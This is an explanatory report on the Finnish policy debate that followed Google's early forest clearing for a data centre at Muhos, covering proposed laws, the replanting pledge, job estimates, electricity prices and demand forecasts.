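A citizens' initiative on data centres collected more than 50,000 signatures within days and was on its way to Finland's parliament by 18 September, according to Virtanen (2026) in *Kansalaisaloite datakeskusten sähkönkäytön rajoittamisesta etenee eduskuntaan*. Parliament must consider any initiative that collects 50,000 signatures within six months, but it can reject the proposal.

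*Google told to halt work on Finnish data centers* (Hong, 2026) quotes the initiative's two main demands. The first is for conditions on grid access, modelled on Ireland's, so that data centres do not endanger the electricity supply or make power more expensive or scarcer for other users. The second is for a data centre fee to compensate society and local communities for environmental damage and resource use.

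Some foreign coverage presented the initiative as a reaction to the felling. Common Dreams' *Finnish Petition Demands Data Center Regulation After Google Felled 250,000 Trees* (2026) reported over 96,400 signatures on 22 October and called the felling illegal, though no court has ruled that it was. Other reports give over 93,000, presumably from an earlier count. The first 50,000 people had signed by the day after the felling dispute became public, so most of them were probably responding to Google's investment plans and the price of electricity. The felling may have attracted many of the 46,000 or so who signed later.

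Avaaz's *Lost forever* is a separate international petition that does concern the trees. It demands a pause on new data centres.

### Proposed changes to the law

Politicians were debating tighter rules for data centres before the felling became a political issue. In June, more than 100 of Finland's 200 MPs signed a bill by Heikki Vestman of the National Coalition Party, according to Demokraatti's *Lakialoite* (2026). The bill would make data centres cover their electricity consumption by building or buying new generation in Finland. A majority of MPs rarely signs an individual member's bill, and the support meant that the economic affairs committee would take it up.

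Ilkka-Pohjalainen's *Hallitus ajaa datakeskushankkeita valvottaviksi* (2026) reported in July that a government draft would require approval for foreign investors' data centre projects. At that point, setting up a data centre did not itself require a permit, although the building, drainage and generators could each need one. Business groups feared that the draft would drive investors away.

On 18 September Ville Skinnari, a Social Democrat MP, proposed an automatic EIA for data centres of at least 50 megawatts, according to Demokraatti's *Ville Skinnarilta aloite* (2026). The limit that applied at Muhos is 300 megawatts of fuel input to the emergency generators. Diesel generators turn roughly 40% of their fuel energy into electricity, so a data centre with less than about 120 megawatts of backup power can fall below that limit, but Skinnari's bill would still require an EIA if the data centre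 were 50 megawatts or larger.

In October, Multala said parliament was considering tougher rules on breaches of environmental permitting. This fifth proposal may be the law that implements the EU directive on environmental crime.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Likely effect on early clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Vestman's bill | New generation to match consumption | None |
| Government draft on foreign investors | Approval of the project | Indirect at most |
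| Citizens' initiative | Grid conditions and a fee | None, though the fee might pay for repairs |
| Skinnari's bill | Automatic EIA from 50 megawatts | None at Muhos, which already needed an EIA |
| Bill on permitting breaches | Tougher rules on breaches | Possibly a deterrent |

All five were still proposals when last reported. Only the bill on permitting breaches comes close to addressing the problem at Muhos, where the developer started work before finishing a required EIA. An explicit ban on starting early, with a penalty, would do so more directly. There is little time to pass any of these changes, because Finland elects a new parliament in April 2027 and unfinished bills and initiatives lapse at the end of the term.

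LVV's reported measures since October have concerned Tuike's two sites, and they apply the existing rules rather than new ones.

### Planting trees on 130 hectares

When LVV issued its suspension notice, Google promised to plant trees on 130 hectares at Muhos. That is about 39% of the area felled there and a quarter of the area felled at the two sites combined.

The replanting compares better with the felling when measured by the number of trees. Google would plant about 260,000 seedlings at the usual density of 2,000 a hectare, slightly more than the 250,000 trees that campaigners estimate were felled. But many seedlings die or are cut when foresters thin the stand, and the rest take several decades to grow as large as the trees they replace.

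In the statement Kiviranta quoted, Google describes the planting as part of its long-term work in the area but does not say whether the 130 hectares are on the felled land. Google also owns more than 400 hectares at Muhos outside the project area. Planting old clear-cuts there would add little, because the owner normally has to regrow the forest anyway.

If the planting is on the felled land, about 200 hectares would remain cleared, which is the EIA Act's limit for clearing forest. This may be a coincidence, and Google has not publicly argued that the planting changes its obligations. The data centre would need an EIA in any case because of its generators.

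Panu Halme, a research professor at the Finnish Environment Institute who studies forest biodiversity, said the plan sounded like "rather cheap marketing talk". According to *Googlen metsitysaikomus Muhoksella ei vakuuta tutkijaa* (Rahko, 2026), ecological compensation for the felling would have to be several times larger. Ecological compensation means improving nature in one place by as much as a project damages it in another.

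The restored area has to be larger than the cleared area because restoration usually improves a site only partly. Suppose clearing reduces a hectare from 60% of its natural condition to zero, while restoring a damaged hectare elsewhere raises it from 40% to 60%. Three hectares would then have to be restored for each one cleared. On these invented figures, the 330 hectares at Muhos would need 990 hectares of restoration, almost eight times what Google has offered. The real ratio could be lower because much of the forest was young and managed for timber, but it would also have to allow for the decades restoration takes and the risk that it fails.

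Grass and young trees hold the soil together within a few years of planting, which reduces the mud in the runoff. A mature stand takes most of a century to grow in northern Finland, and old trees, thick dead wood and the species that depend on them take longer to return. Planting will help least in the areas that contractors first spared for their biodiversity and then felled in July.

Planting trees may not be the best way to repair the former peatland. Restoring a drained peatland usually means blocking the ditches so the ground becomes wet again, which would also slow the formation of acid. Google's September announcement included restoring peatland and wetland next to its sites, but did not give the size of the areas.

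### Jobs and output

In its September announcement, Google estimated the economic effects of the whole 13-billion-euro programme:

| | Construction, 2027–2028 | Once operating |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs supported across Finland | more than 37,000 | 7,000 |
| Of which in construction | about 16,000 | not given |
| Contribution to GDP | 3.6 billion euros a year | not given |

The announcement names neither the people who calculated these figures nor their method. Without the method, nobody outside the company can check them.

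The output figure of 3.6 billion euros a year is plausible. Google plans to spend an average of 6.5 billion euros a year, so a little over half of the spending would become Finnish output. Much of the rest would presumably go on imported servers and other equipment. The contribution would equal about 1.3% of Finland's GDP, which is roughly 280 billion euros, for two years.

The 7,000 permanent jobs "supported" include those at equipment suppliers and at the shops and restaurants where workers spend their wages, so fewer people than that must work at the data centres. Economic models of this kind also tend to count gross jobs, which include the job of an electrician who would otherwise have worked on a hospital, even though Finland has gained no employment. The net gain is larger when many builders are out of work.

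The permanent jobs are less than a fifth of the number during construction, but they last longer. The 37,000 jobs during two years of construction amount to 74,000 years of work, which 7,000 permanent jobs would match in just under 11 years. The long-term benefit therefore depends on how long the data centres operate and how many workers they need as technology changes.

None of these figures is for Muhos alone. Vainio and Uusitalo found that construction companies were already reserving plots in Muhos in September, and that Hamina and Kajaani expected hundreds of new jobs at first. Muhos can also expect property tax revenue and the 26 million euros from its land use agreement. Google's community fund provides 31 million euros over four years for all four municipalities, with 10 million of it reserved for research and innovation.

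### Electricity use and prices

Vestman supports data centres in principle, but warned that if they tie up existing generation for years, Finnish homes and businesses will pay higher prices.

In the Nordic electricity market, the price in each hour depends largely on the most expensive power needed to meet demand. A data centre adds demand around the clock, so the market needs expensive power more often, especially on cold, windless days. A long-term contract fixes what Google pays a power company, but does not by itself add electricity to the grid. Other customers are protected from higher prices only if new supply arrives with the new demand, or if the contract keeps open a plant that would otherwise have closed.

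Google's contracts do some of both. Half of Loviisa's output is about 4 terawatt-hours a year, and 629 megawatts of onshore wind might produce another 2. The low end of the regional conservation association's estimate for Muhos is 1 gigawatt. If the site draws 70% of that on average, it would use about 6 terawatt-hours a year, as much as those contracts would supply. Google would still need electricity for Kajaani, Vaala and Hamina. Its planned 94-megawatt battery could cover less than a tenth of the full load at Muhos, and probably only for a few hours.

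Google's strongest reply is that its contract with Fortum keeps the Loviisa nuclear plant open beyond 2030. Losing the plant would probably raise electricity prices more than one data centre would. The argument depends on a claim by Fortum, which benefits from the contract, that it could not have financed the life extension another way.

Critics also question how much the state gains from data centres. Johannes Yrttiaho, a Left Alliance MP, proposed ending their tax benefit in a 2025 budget motion, *Talousarvioaloite määrärahan lisäämisestä sähköveron tuottoon datakeskusten verotuen poistosta johtuen*. According to Yrttiaho, data centres then paid 0.05 cents of electricity tax per kilowatt-hour, compared with the general rate of 2.24 cents. He put the lost revenue at 33 million euros, which corresponds to about 1.5 terawatt-hours of electricity use. At the same rates, using 6 terawatt-hours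 a year at Muhos would bring a tax benefit of about 130 million euros a year.

### Planned and built data centres

Citing a report by the government-appointed investigator Veli-Matti Mattila, Yrttiaho told parliament that Finland had 33 data centres in September 2025 (Eduskunta). Press reports put the number in planning at 145. *Meet the data center capital of Europe* (Hong, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and TikTok have together committed over 30.2 billion dollars to Finland, and Google's programme accounts for about half of that.

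Fingrid has reportedly estimated that Finland's electricity demand could rise by up to 40% if developers build every project with an agreed grid connection. The country uses roughly 85 terawatt-hours a year, so a 40% rise would add about 34. Four data centres constantly drawing a gigawatt each, the estimate for Muhos, would use that much. Future demand therefore depends mostly on whether a few very large projects go ahead, rather than on how many projects there are.

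Many of the 145 projects will probably never open. A developer needs land, zoning, permits, a grid connection, customers and finance, and a project can fail for lack of any of them. Developers may also pursue several sites and build on only one, or reserve grid capacity in the hope of selling the project on. A finished data centre may still take years to fill with servers. Its grid connection limits how much power it can draw at once but doesn't show how much it will use on average. Even at Muhos, nobody had applied for a building permit when Google announced the investment.

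The 40% figure is therefore best read as an upper bound for the connections agreed so far. It is still useful to Fingrid, which has to plan power lines years before it knows which customers will connect.

Early clearing is confirmed at only one other data centre site, Tuike's own at Otanmäki. Other developers may also have cleared land early without being noticed, since the felling at Muhos began six months before it became a national issue. LVV could use satellite images to check other sites with unfinished assessments, as journalists did at Muhos.
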